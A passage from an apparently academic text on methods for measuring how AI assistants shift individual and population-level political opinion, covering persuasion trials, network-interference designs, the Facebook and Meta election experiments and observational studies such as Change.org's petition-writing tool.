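where $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are a person's answers before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. The coefficient $b_1$ is 0.34, and it falls to 0.25 if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original opinion. This method tracks how much of each person's change lasted, whatever caused the change. A baseline needs the difference between the randomly formed groups at the later date. On candidate preference that difference was 26% of the original gap, or about three quarters of a point, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

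Lin and colleagues defend their method with 400 simulated scenarios, in which the direct comparison of groups found a significant effect 41% of the time and their regression 85% of the time. The direct comparison found fewer because a shrunken effect is hard to detect in a sample of this size. They accept that the regression is correlational, but think confounding is unlikely because $t_0$ and $t_1$ were only minutes apart. This is a fair reason to expect that some of the effect lasted, but a poor basis for a precise figure of one third. The comparisons with a control group in the other two trials are better support for a figure of that order.

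### Assistants behaving as shipped

In all these trials, the experimenters instructed the model to change the participant's mind. Even the simplest instruction Hackenburg and colleagues tried was to be as persuasive as possible. Someone who asks an assistant to explain rent control gives it no such instruction, and its developer may have trained it to present several views. The trials therefore probably overestimate how much an ordinary answer changes opinions.

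The election experiments may resemble ordinary use in some respects. Lin and colleagues report that they told their American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only at the debriefing. These participants therefore approached the conversation much as a user approaches an assistant, without expecting advocacy. This account contradicts a press release from Nature Asia (2025), which describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

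Two experiments published in 2026 come closer to everyday tasks. In one, published in *Science Advances*, people wrote with a biased autocomplete. In the other, published in *PNAS Nexus*, GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. Autocomplete is an ordinary use of AI, but this tool was deliberately biased, so the experiment doesn't measure how far commercial autocomplete leans. The experiment with default summaries is better evidence about assistants as shipped. It also measured the effect on readers, which the text audits by Tsirtsis and colleagues did not.

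The choice of comparison text matters more when the assistant is tested as shipped, because a neutral answer also changes opinions. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to three groups.

| Group | Average support for rent control |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 50 |
| Conversation with a version that does not lean | 52 |
| Conversation with the assistant as shipped | 55 |

The assistant as shipped adds five points compared with no conversation. Two of those points come from learning about the subject, and three come from the assistant's lean. If a trial included only the no-conversation and shipped-assistant groups, researchers would attribute all five points to the developer. The middle group provides the neutral-version baseline for individual users.

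### What random assignment identifies

It is tempting to read more into a trial than who was assigned to what. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set out which effects a randomised conversation identifies. They treat a chatbot as a policy $\pi$, in the same sense as in the policy baseline, and define the policy effect as the average difference in opinion between people assigned to one policy and people assigned to another:

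$$\tau_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(\pi)-Y_i(\pi')\big].$$

Random assignment identifies this effect if each policy is well defined and stays the same throughout, everyone has some chance of receiving either, and nobody's opinion depends on what other participants were assigned. The experiment can compare two systems, or compare one system with no conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) allows both comparisons because it randomly assigned participants in its chatbot groups to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, and gave others a placebo.

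The effect of what the chatbot said is hard to isolate because the participant also shapes the conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a trial in which a chatbot is instructed to be rude. A therapist calms the exchange down, while an internet troll insults the bot at once and the exchange turns vicious. Both participants had the same assignment, but their conversations differed for reasons that probably also affect their political opinions. Comparing people who had rude conversations with people who had polite ones would therefore mix the effect of rudeness with existing differences between the participants.

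Randomising individual messages would remove that problem, but a message that contains more facts may also be longer and sound more expert. Researchers could not tell from the data which of these changed the reader's mind. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling.

The distinction matters for the best-known finding about how chatbots persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned instructions to their models, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. This difference is a policy effect, so random assignment identifies it. They also found that instructions that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This second figure is an association, because an instruction that adds claims also changes other things about the conversation. Adding one claim to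 an otherwise identical conversation might have a smaller or larger effect.

Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. The gap between the two groups shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This is strong evidence that the instruction made the chatbots less persuasive. It also suggests that much of their persuasive effect came from facts, but a chatbot barred from reasoned argument may also have seemed evasive or ill-informed.

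A collective-effect constraint caps the total change in opinion, so applying it does not require measuring the effect of content. That effect would matter for a rule, like the one considered earlier, that permitted informing people but not slanted wording. Such a rule would be hard to apply, though it sounds attractive, especially because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A court would need to know the effect of content, which random assignment to a chatbot does not identify, and Fresh and Shin doubt that the extra assumptions needed to identify it hold in most conversations.

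Estimating even the policy effect requires the policy to stay the same throughout the experiment. Fresh and Shin give the example of a model that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on later participants, so the last participant faces a different system from the first. Commercial assistants also change in more obvious ways, because their developers update them and some remember earlier chats with the same user.

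### From one person to a population

Suppose a trial has produced a sound estimate for one person. The simplest way to turn it into an estimate for a country is to multiply three numbers:

$$\text{shift in average opinion}=\text{reach}\times\text{effect on a user}\times\text{share that persists}.$$

Say that 10% of a population discusses an election with an assistant that favours one candidate. The 10% is invented. Take an effect of 3.9 points, about what the most responsive group of American voters showed, and let a third of it last. The result is

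$$0.10\times 3.9\times \tfrac13 = 0.13 \text{ points}.$$

These are points on the scale from Harris to Trump, not points of vote share, which could move by more or less depending on how many people sit near the middle. On its face, the result suggests that the effect of an assistant built to campaign would hardly show up in a national poll, but the following reasonable changes to the calculation lead to quite different answers.

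| Change to the calculation | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The effect in daily life is 14% of the effect in the trial | 0.02 |
| Half of the conversations favour the other candidate | 0 |
| Each user moves non-users too, and spillover is three times the direct effect | 0.52 |
| One conversation a month for a year, with a third of what is left surviving each month | 0.20 |
| The same, but the third that survives the first month never fades | 1.56 |

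The 14% comes from a survey by Chen and colleagues, who asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues did not ask about chatbots. People who choose to ask an assistant a question may give it more attention than they give an advertisement, in which case 14% is too low.

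The third row covers opposing messages. If users of one assistant hear mostly one side and users of another hear mostly the other, average opinion may stay the same even though both groups' views change. A rule about the spread of opinion would still detect this. Campaigns also respond to each other, and an opposing campaign could respond effectively with advertisements, since those that Chen and colleagues tested were as persuasive as the chatbot.

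The assumption that spillover is three times the direct effect comes from the first of the two countries used earlier to explain why surveys cannot reveal spillover. Like the 10%, it is not an estimate, and a trial on individuals provides no information about it.

The last two rows differ only in what happens to an effect after the first month, and none of the trials described here followed people long enough to show which is more accurate. Both rows also assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first. It might be less persuasive, because the user has already heard the arguments, or more, because the user has come to trust the assistant, as Chen and colleagues expect. An assistant also accumulates information about its user over time. This may add little to its persuasiveness, since giving models personal information raised their effect by less than half a point on average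 in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. But those models had only a few facts and a short statement of opinion, while an assistant may have a year of conversations. A trial that randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant for several months and measured their opinions throughout would be a better guide than multiplying the effect of one conversation.

If the limit were one point, the assistant would break the rule only in the last row. Every row uses the same 3.9 points from the trial, so a more precise trial of a single chat would not determine whether the assistant complies.

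### Who has the conversation

A trial on paid volunteers cannot measure reach, because it sets reach to 100%. To estimate how many people would talk to a political chatbot if nobody made them, Chen and colleagues placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. On their estimates, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Those votes equal 0.04% of the people shown the advertisement, even assuming, generously, that the chatbot works as well outside the trial as in it.

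This is good evidence about a campaign that has to recruit its audience, but it provides little evidence about a general assistant, whose users arrive with their own questions. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six chatbot services in March 2025. That count is too broad for the calculation, since most of those users may be asking about recipes or code. The calculation needs the share of the population that raises the issue named in the rule with this particular assistant during the period the rule covers. Researchers can ask about that directly in a survey. A general question about using AI for political information would overstate the share, because it would count people who asked about foreign policy or how to register to vote as reached on rent control.

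People who ask an assistant about politics also select themselves. The calculation needs the effect on them, but a trial measures the average effect on the people it recruited, which may be too low or too high. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found larger effects on people who trusted AI more. If those are also the people who ask assistants about politics, the trial's average is too low for them. But Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that their paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta, which would make the trial's average too high.

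An experimenter can reduce this problem by recruiting people who already use an assistant for politics and randomly varying the version they get. But the result then applies only to current users, and later users may differ from them.

### The control group lives among users

The control groups in these trials went without one AI conversation but still had access to AI. For example, a participant in the UK control group could close the survey and ask ChatGPT about the same issue.

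In the formula from the section on theory, $Y_i=a+d\,z_i+s\,\bar z$, the trial recovers the direct effect $d$. But the control group's average is $a+s\,\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the share of people in the country who use the assistant, so it differs from the no-AI baseline $a$ by $s\,\bar z$.

Interference is a minor problem within such a trial. A few thousand strangers recruited across a country seldom influence one another, so the condition that Fresh and Shin require roughly holds. Interference becomes a problem when someone uses the result to make a decision that would change $\bar z$, such as a ban.

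The effect of each conversation may also shrink as people have more of them. If an assistant's arguments about a policy move a person four points the first time and not at all after that, a trial before the launch would find an effect of four points. Once three quarters of the public had heard the arguments, the same trial would find an effect of only one point, because three quarters of the participants in both groups would already have moved. By then the assistant would have raised average opinion by three points. A regulator who repeated the trial every year would see the measured effect fall while the total effect grew, and might conclude that the assistant was becoming harmless.

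Restricting the trial to people who have never used an assistant would avoid this, but such people are a shrinking and unusual group. Another option is to pay randomly chosen users to give up an assistant for several weeks. For those users, this resembles the removal baseline, in which people are also free to switch to a rival. But other people's use of the assistant doesn't change, and participants still encounter friends, colleagues and journalists whose opinions it may already have influenced.

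## Experiments on connected populations

A trial on a few thousand strangers misses spillover because it barely changes each participant's surroundings. To measure spillover, an experimenter has to change the assistant for many connected people at once, or track a whole population's average opinion while the assistant spreads through it.

The two invented countries from the section on theory are a useful test for such designs. Without the assistant, average opinion would be 40 in the first and 43 in the second. The direct effect is 2 points in both, but spillover raises the global effect to 8 points in the first. To recover the global effect, a design has to distinguish the two countries even though surveys give the same results in both when a random half of each population has the assistant.

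### Whole regions at once

The most direct design randomises groups of people instead of individuals. The experimenter divides the population into clusters, such as regions, towns or circles of friends, and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether everyone in it gets the assistant or nobody does. If people never influence anyone outside their own cluster, opinions in the clusters with the assistant are the same as if the whole country had it, and opinions in the other clusters are the same as if nobody had it. The difference in average opinion between the two sets of clusters is then the global effect, which is 8 points in the first country and 2 in the second.

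In practice, some influence crosses cluster boundaries. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (Yu, Airoldi and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the resulting error. The formula assumes that each treated person adds a fixed amount to each other person's outcome, regardless of who else has the treatment. Under that assumption, comparing clusters captures the direct effect and the spillover within clusters, but misses the spillover between them.

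A clustered experiment can miss a large part of the global effect. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (Chin, 2019) cites an experiment at LinkedIn where the best available clustering kept only 35.59% of connections inside a cluster. If clusters in the first country were like these and influence were equal along every connection, an experiment there would measure 2 + 0.356 × 6 = 4.1 points, about half the global effect. Clustering works better in populations made up of nearly separate communities, such as the Chinese villages in a weather insurance experiment that Chin reanalyses. Facebook is the opposite case, with an average distance of 3.5 steps between two users in 2016.

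Faridani and Niehaus (2026), in *Linear estimation of global average treatment effects*, allow anyone to influence anyone else, but assume that influence fades with distance at least as fast as some power $\gamma$. They compare people for whom everyone within a chosen radius is treated with people for whom everyone within that radius is untreated. Small clusters leave too few people of either kind, so they recommend large clusters when the priority is to estimate the global effect.

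Even with the best design, the guaranteed error shrinks slowly as the number of people $n$ grows. In a space with $d$ dimensions, it shrinks no faster than

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\gamma)} .$$

A map has two dimensions, so $d$ is 2. If influence is inversely proportional to the square of distance, halving the error takes eight times as many people, compared with four times in an ordinary trial. If influence is inversely proportional to distance, halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

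Faridani and Niehaus developed this method for economic programmes and apply it to cash transfers in rural Kenya, where distance is a sensible measure of who affects whom. Distance is less suitable for opinions, since a post can reach people across a country as easily as people nearby. A language border probably blocks more of an assistant's influence than a hundred kilometres does.

### How many regions it takes

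A regional experiment has only as many independent comparisons as it has regions, however many people live in them. Suppose average opinion varies between regions with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 points, and each arm of the experiment has $m$ regions. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time is

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/m}.$$

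With 20 regions per arm, this is about 2.7 points. Detecting a one-point effect takes about 141 regions per arm, or 282 in total.

Adjusting for a poll taken before the experiment reduces these numbers, because regions that favoured a policy last year tend to favour it this year. The last column of the table includes this adjustment and uses an invented correlation of 0.9 between a region's earlier and later opinion.

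| Regions | Smallest detectable effect | With an earlier poll |
|---|---|---|
| 27 EU member states, split 13 and 14 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 per arm | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 US states, 25 per arm | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 141 per arm | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

These figures assume that pollsters measure each region's opinion exactly. A survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points for a share near 50%, which raises the number of regions needed per arm from 141 to about 181. Larger surveys can reduce this error but not the real differences between regions.

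The experimenter could get more regions by drawing smaller ones, but more influence would then cross the borders. For a nationwide assistant and a limit of one point, there may be no suitable region size, because there may be too few large regions to detect the effect, and an experiment with small regions would miss much of it.

### Different shares in different regions

An experimenter can vary the share of people in each region who get the assistant, rather than giving it to everyone or no one. She assigns each region a share at random, then picks the people within the region at random. With shares of 25% and 75%, non-users' averages in the first country differ by 3 points between the two groups of regions, which implies 6 points of spillover at full use. In the second country, the averages don't differ.

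This design separates spillover from the direct effect, which the all-or-nothing design cannot do. But it still requires regions that do not influence one another, and because no region reaches 0% or 100%, it also requires an assumption about the shape of the response. Faridani and Niehaus point out that when neighbours can have different assignments, almost no one has entirely treated or entirely untreated surroundings. The researcher then has to assume that opinion rises in roughly a straight line with the share of users. A collective-effect constraint concerns the total effect, so the all-or-nothing design suits it better where feasible.

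### A poll before the launch

Yu and colleagues found a way to estimate the global effect without separate regions or any knowledge of the network. They take a population's average outcome before anyone has the treatment, treat a random fraction $p$ of people, and measure the whole population's average again. Their estimate is

$$\frac{\text{average afterwards}-\text{average beforehand}}{p}.$$

With half the population treated, the first country moves from 40 to 44 and the second from 43 to 44. Dividing each change by 0.5 gives the correct answers, 8 for the first country and 2 for the second.

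The method works because each person has a fixed total influence if effects add up. This is the amount that giving them the assistant would add to everyone's opinions, including their own. The global effect is the average of these influences over the population. The experiment measures the combined influence of the people who received the assistant, regardless of whom they influenced. Since these people are a random sample, their average influence should be close to the population's.

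But a random sample can miss a few very influential people. The estimate is guaranteed to become precise in a large population only if $p$ is much larger than $d_{\max}^2/n$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of people that any one person influences. In a country of 64 million, this ratio reaches 1 when someone influences 8,000 people. A newsreader influences far more, so the guarantee does not apply to a population that includes one.

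The method also assumes that opinion would have stayed the same without the assistant. Dividing by $p$ magnifies any drift from other causes. If the assistant goes to a fifth of the population and the news moves average opinion by half a point, the estimate is off by 2.5 points. Researchers could measure the drift in regions left out of the launch, but only if the assistant's influence does not reach them.

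Launching in several stages helps to check whether the effect grows in proportion to the share of people using the assistant. Suppose spillover in the first country grew steadily to 6 points until half the population had the assistant, then stopped growing. Average opinion would be 43.5 with a quarter of people using it and 47 with half. A straight line through these averages and the initial 40 reaches 54 at full use, which implies a global effect of 14. The true average at full use would be 48. A third stage at 75% would reveal the error, because the average would be 47.5 instead of the 50.5 the line predicts.

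It is too late for a pre-launch poll if an assistant is already in wide use, but the developer could use the same design to introduce a neutral version, with current opinion as the starting point. The result would show how far opinion would move if everyone used that version from now on. Switching would not undo influence that has already lasted, so the full neutral-version baseline could be further from current opinion than this result suggests.

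### Following average opinion as it moves

The timing of the second poll matters because arguments take time to spread. Suppose the developer gives the assistant to a random half of each population, and everyone in the first country adjusts once a month to last month's average opinion, with the strong conformity described in the theory section.

| Average opinion | First country | Second country |
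|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 40.00 | 43.00 |
| After one month | 41.00 | 44.00 |
| After two months | 41.75 | 44.00 |
| After three months | 42.31 | 44.00 |
| Eventually | 44.00 | 44.00 |

A researcher who applied Yu and colleagues' formula after one month would get 2 points in both countries. She would have to wait until opinion settled to get 8 points in the first country.

Causal message passing uses the path of outcomes over time. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2023) models each person's outcome as a weighted sum of "messages" from everyone in the previous period. Each message depends on the sender's latest outcome, treatment and personal characteristics. Nobody observes the weights, but in a large population individual differences average out, so each period's average outcome follows from the previous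 period's average and the share of people treated.

The researcher summarises the outcomes in each period, then fits a rule that predicts each period's summary from the previous one. She runs the rule forward twice, once with everybody treated and once with nobody treated. In the first country, the launch adds 1 point in the first month with half the population treated, so treating everyone would add 2 points a month. Opinion rises by another 0.75 points in the second month, so 75% of the previous month's rise carries over. The total effect at full use is $2/(1-0.75)=8$ points. In the second country nothing carries over, so the total is 2 points.

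The calculation is very sensitive to small errors when much of each rise carries over. If the second poll in the first country were 41.85 instead of 41.75, the estimated carry-over would be 85% and the global effect 13.3 points. If it were 41.65, the global effect would be 5.7 points. A typical national poll cannot measure opinion to a tenth of a point. Data from more periods help, as do data from groups within the population that received the assistant at different times.

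Causal message passing also assumes that influence follows stable rules during the experiment. An election campaign that made people argue more would break this assumption. Shirani and Bayati treat the strength of influence between each pair of people as an independent random draw from a bell curve. They expect their results to hold more widely, but this model poorly describes the influence of a newsreader who reaches a whole country at once.

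*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) tested causal message passing on two commercial field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. The participants provided a service, like drivers for a ride-sharing company, and affected one another through shared customers. The benchmark was a method that uses data on which participants shared customers. Causal message passing does not use these data, but its estimates had the same sign as the benchmark's for all three outcomes in both experiments. In one experiment, both methods' estimates for all three outcomes had the opposite sign from those of an analysis that ignored spillover.

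This is encouraging, but the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy. The two methods agreed on statistical significance in only three of the six cases, although these included the main outcome in both experiments. Tan and colleagues published only signs and significance, for confidentiality reasons, and nobody knows the true effects. The results therefore do not help to check estimates of effect size, which a rule with a limit in points needs.

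### When some of the accounts are AI

When some accounts in a social media experiment belong to AI programs, averaging over all accounts gives the wrong answer about people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) extends causal message passing to this case. The method requires a probability that each account is human, for example from a bot detector. The researcher forms groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and their exposure to the treatment, fits one rule to all the groups, and uses it to predict the outcomes of a group containing only humans.

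The researcher never learns which accounts are human, but the probabilities must be right on average for each group. The treatment must also leave the mix of humans and AI accounts unchanged.

Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating platform with 200 users, half of them bots. The treatment, a post about a couple who had met there, raised engagement by 0.505 actions per round among the simulated humans and lowered it by 0.418 among the bots, so the average effect was 0.043. Methods that did not separate humans from bots estimated almost no effect. The new method, using a bot detector of middling quality, estimated the effect on the simulated humans with an average error of 0.037. However, these "humans" were also language models, instructed to be optimistic, and the experiment measured engagement, not opinion.

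An experiment on public opinion can avoid part of this problem by polling people instead of analysing posts. AI accounts would then affect the result only by influencing the people who answer the poll, and the global effect should include that influence.

### Using a map of friendships

A researcher who knows who is connected to whom can use the network in the analysis even when the experiment randomised individuals. Chin's method describes each person's surroundings with a few variables, such as the number and fraction of their friends who are treated. The researcher fits a statistical model of how outcomes depend on these variables, then uses it to predict everyone's outcome with all friends treated and with none treated. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimated global effect.

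The method allows flexible models, but it assumes that whatever the model leaves out averages zero under every possible assignment, which random assignment does not guarantee. If friends of friends matter and the model includes only friends, this assumption may fail, and researchers generally cannot detect the failure from the data. Chin compares the assumption to those behind studies without randomisation.

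The model also has to extrapolate far beyond the data. If everyone has 100 contacts and a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, almost everyone will have between 35 and 65 contacts who use it. The model must use this range to predict what happens when none or all of a person's contacts use it.

Recent work on such networks gives stronger guarantees, but only for the average direct effect. *Treatment effect estimation under convergent network interference* (Park and Wager, 2026) assumes that a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and on the fraction of their neighbours who are treated. It also assumes "convergence", meaning that the network's large-scale shape and the way people respond stabilise as the population grows. Under these conditions, standard estimates of the average direct effect behave predictably even when everyone has very many neighbours. In the first country,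 this would give a reliable estimate of the 2-point direct effect, but estimating the other 6 points would still require one of the designs above.

### Facebook's voting messages

The best-known experiment on friend-to-friend effects took place on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections. It randomly assigned messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million users, and the researchers matched about 6 million of them to public voting records. The message directly led about 60,000 people to vote and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing only users who did and did not get the message would have captured less than a fifth of the total effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) summarises these results and reports a repeat of the experiment in 2012.

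In 2012 the researchers matched 15 million users. Turnout was 74.08% among people eligible to see both a banner and posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91% among people eligible to see neither. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, the effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Even with 14 million people in one group and 150,000 in the other, the effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

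To measure spillover, Jones and colleagues counted how many of each person's close friends were in the banner group. People had about five close friends on average, and each additional friend in the group raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 points. To test whether this result could be random, they kept the friendship network fixed, reshuffled the treatments 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. In 99% of the reshuffles, the estimate fell between −0.09 and 0.07. They conclude that the experiment added about 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

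The figure for friends depends on a long extrapolation because 98% of users were in the banner group. Among people with five close friends, about 99.6% would have had at least four in that group. The data therefore provide a lot of evidence about the difference between having four friends in the group and having five, but very little about having none, which is the relevant case for a world without the message. The total assumes that every friend adds the same amount, and it leaves out weaker ties and friends of friends.

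These experiments measured turnout, which researchers can look up in public records. Measuring an assistant's effect on opinion would require surveys, and a survey large enough to detect an effect of a quarter of a point would be expensive.

### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of larger interventions. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election and the rest to do so for one week. Deactivation reduced political participation, mainly online. The estimated effects on polarisation, views of the candidates, the perceived legitimacy of the election and turnout were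 precise and close to zero. Deactivating Facebook may have lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Other experiments in the series changed what users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that reducing content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test. According to a Cato Institute summary, the advertisements had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes.

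These results do not rule out an effect of the platforms on public opinion, because nearly everyone the participants knew went on as before. Allcott and colleagues caution that removing a platform altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover.

Another study in the series, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), which appears in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, compared Meta's ranked feed, the control, with one that showed the newest posts first. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feed, so readers could wrongly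 conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would.

Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the two feeds as they were during those months. The objection is to using the result as evidence about the ranking at other times. An experiment on an assistant could have the same problem. If the developer made the current version more cautious about politics halfway through a test against a neutral version, the two would differ less, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of the version people had been using before.

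### Who could run the experiment

The developer is in the best position to run an experiment on a connected population. An outside researcher can pay volunteers to stop using an assistant, but only the developer can give a whole region a different version, choose at random which regions get it first, and keep both versions unchanged until the experiment ends. The developer also has records of how much people in each region use the assistant. But the developer of a standalone assistant usually doesn't have a map of users' friendships, as Facebook does, so regional designs and repeated polls are more suitable than methods that require such a map.

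But the developer also has an interest in finding a small effect. It could choose an issue on which the assistant barely leans, stop before spillover has built up, or publish only favourable results. The 2020 studies offer a partial model for preventing this. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, Meta could not block publication, and the academics received no payment. The deactivation study's team also registered its analysis plan before the data were available.

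Even so, Meta drew the sample, deactivated the accounts and controlled the ranking. In an experiment on an assistant, independent researchers should carry out the random assignment themselves and commission the polls. They should also have a dated record of every change to the model and its instructions, which would reveal a problem like the one Bagchi and colleagues describe.

Consent is harder to arrange for experiments on whole regions. Everyone in the deactivation experiments gave informed consent, but of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited, only 52,821 (about 0.5%) agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. An experiment on so few scattered volunteers cannot change the surroundings of a typical person. Estimating the global effect with whole regions requires changing the assistant for people who have not individually agreed, and the change also affects people who never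 use the assistant.

The choice of treatment can reduce this problem. Developers already change their assistants without asking each user, and releasing a more neutral version to regions in random order exposes nobody to more slant than they would have met anyway. Deliberately adding slant in some regions would be much harder to justify. An independent ethics board could approve the neutral release on condition that the developer announces the experiment in general terms, publishes the details afterwards and lets users opt out. If few users opted out and the researchers still counted them as part of their region, the experiment would be only slightly weaker.

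Experiments during elections require more caution, because a one-point shift in a closely divided region could change who wins. An experiment on a policy issue between elections would be less risky, though its result might not apply to a campaign.

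## Observing populations before and after release

Companies have released assistants to whole countries, updated them and sometimes withdrawn them. Nobody planned these changes as experiments, but researchers can compare opinion before and after a change, or between places with and without the assistant. They do not need the developer's help, but they have to estimate how opinion would have moved over the same period without the change.

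### Three ways to estimate the missing trend

Suppose an assistant launches in one country but not in two others, and pollsters ask about the same policy in all three.

| Support for the policy | Two years before launch | Just before launch | A year after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the assistant | 48 | 50 | 56 |
| Neighbouring country | 44 | 46 | 50 |
| Distant country | 54 | 56 | 57 |
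| Mix: 60% neighbouring, 40% distant | 48 | 50 | 52.8 |

A before-and-after comparison, which assumes no change from other causes, gives an effect of six points. If the researcher assumes instead that the earlier trend of one point a year would have continued, the estimate falls to five points.

The second method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison country $C$ from the change in the country with the assistant, $T$:

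$$\text{effect}=\big(Y^{T}_{\text{after}}-Y^{T}_{\text{before}}\big)-\big(Y^{C}_{\text{after}}-Y^{C}_{\text{before}}\big).$$

This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that support would have changed by the same amount in both countries if neither had the assistant. Researchers usually check whether the two countries moved together before the launch. In this example, both comparison countries pass the check, because support rose by two points in all three countries before the launch. But the estimated effect is two points when the neighbouring country is the comparison and five when the distant one is. The check can therefore reveal some bad comparisons but not all of them.

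A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unaffected series, chosen to match the affected one before an event and used as its baseline afterwards. The researcher picks weights $w_j$ that are never negative and add up to 1, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{t\,\le\,\text{launch}}\Big(Y^{T}_t-\sum_j w_j\,Y^{j}_t\Big)^2 .$$

The 60–40 mix in the table matches the first country exactly in both earlier polls and reaches 52.8 a year after the launch, so the estimated effect is 3.2 points. This estimate is correct if the mix would have kept tracking the country without the launch. Two polls are far too few to make that believable, since a mix can match two numbers by luck. A match over several years of monthly data is much less likely to be luck.

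The last two methods also need comparison countries that the assistant has not affected. If edited posts spread to the neighbouring country and raise support there by one point, the difference-in-differences estimate will be one point too low.

### A ten-week delay on Change.org

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. The tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October, and in Australia in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the ten weeks between these launches for a difference-in-differences analysis of about 277,000 petitions. The researchers excluded an earlier test period because they could not tell which users had the tool.

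Access to the tool lengthened the median petition from 110 words to about 165 and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. The average similarity between two petitions rose from 0.583 to 0.638 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The tool did not make petitions more successful. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.7.

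This is surprising because human raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers who felt less ownership of a petition may have done less to share it. If the last explanation is right, signatures are a poor proxy for opinion because they partly measure how hard the writer worked to find supporters. In any case, the result is a reason not to infer a change in opinion from a change in text.

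The comparison here is close to a removal baseline for one tool. Australians could still ask ChatGPT to write a petition, and Corpus and colleagues assumed that people did so equally often in all four countries. Levels of detectable AI writing were similar in Australia and the other countries before the launch, which supports this assumption. The researchers estimated the effect of having access to the tool rather than using it, because they could not reliably tell who used it. Their classifier suggested that the tool was used for over half of the petitions written by people with access.

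New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their petitions had not followed parallel trends beforehand, so Corpus and colleagues included them in a synthetic control instead and got consistent results.

The same ten weeks would have been much less useful for studying opinion. In October 2023 Australia held a referendum on creating an Indigenous advisory body to parliament. The campaign is unlikely to explain a sudden change in the length and reading level of petitions, but it could easily have moved Australian opinion by several points. With Australia as the only comparison country, a difference-in-differences estimate would have counted that movement as an effect of the writing tool in the opposite direction.

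### How podcasters started to say "delve"

ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, so few countries could serve as a comparison. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026) avoided this problem by comparing words instead of places.

They began by measuring which words the models behind ChatGPT use more often than people do. They asked several versions of GPT to polish human-written texts, then compared how often each word appeared before and after. In one set of scientific abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380.

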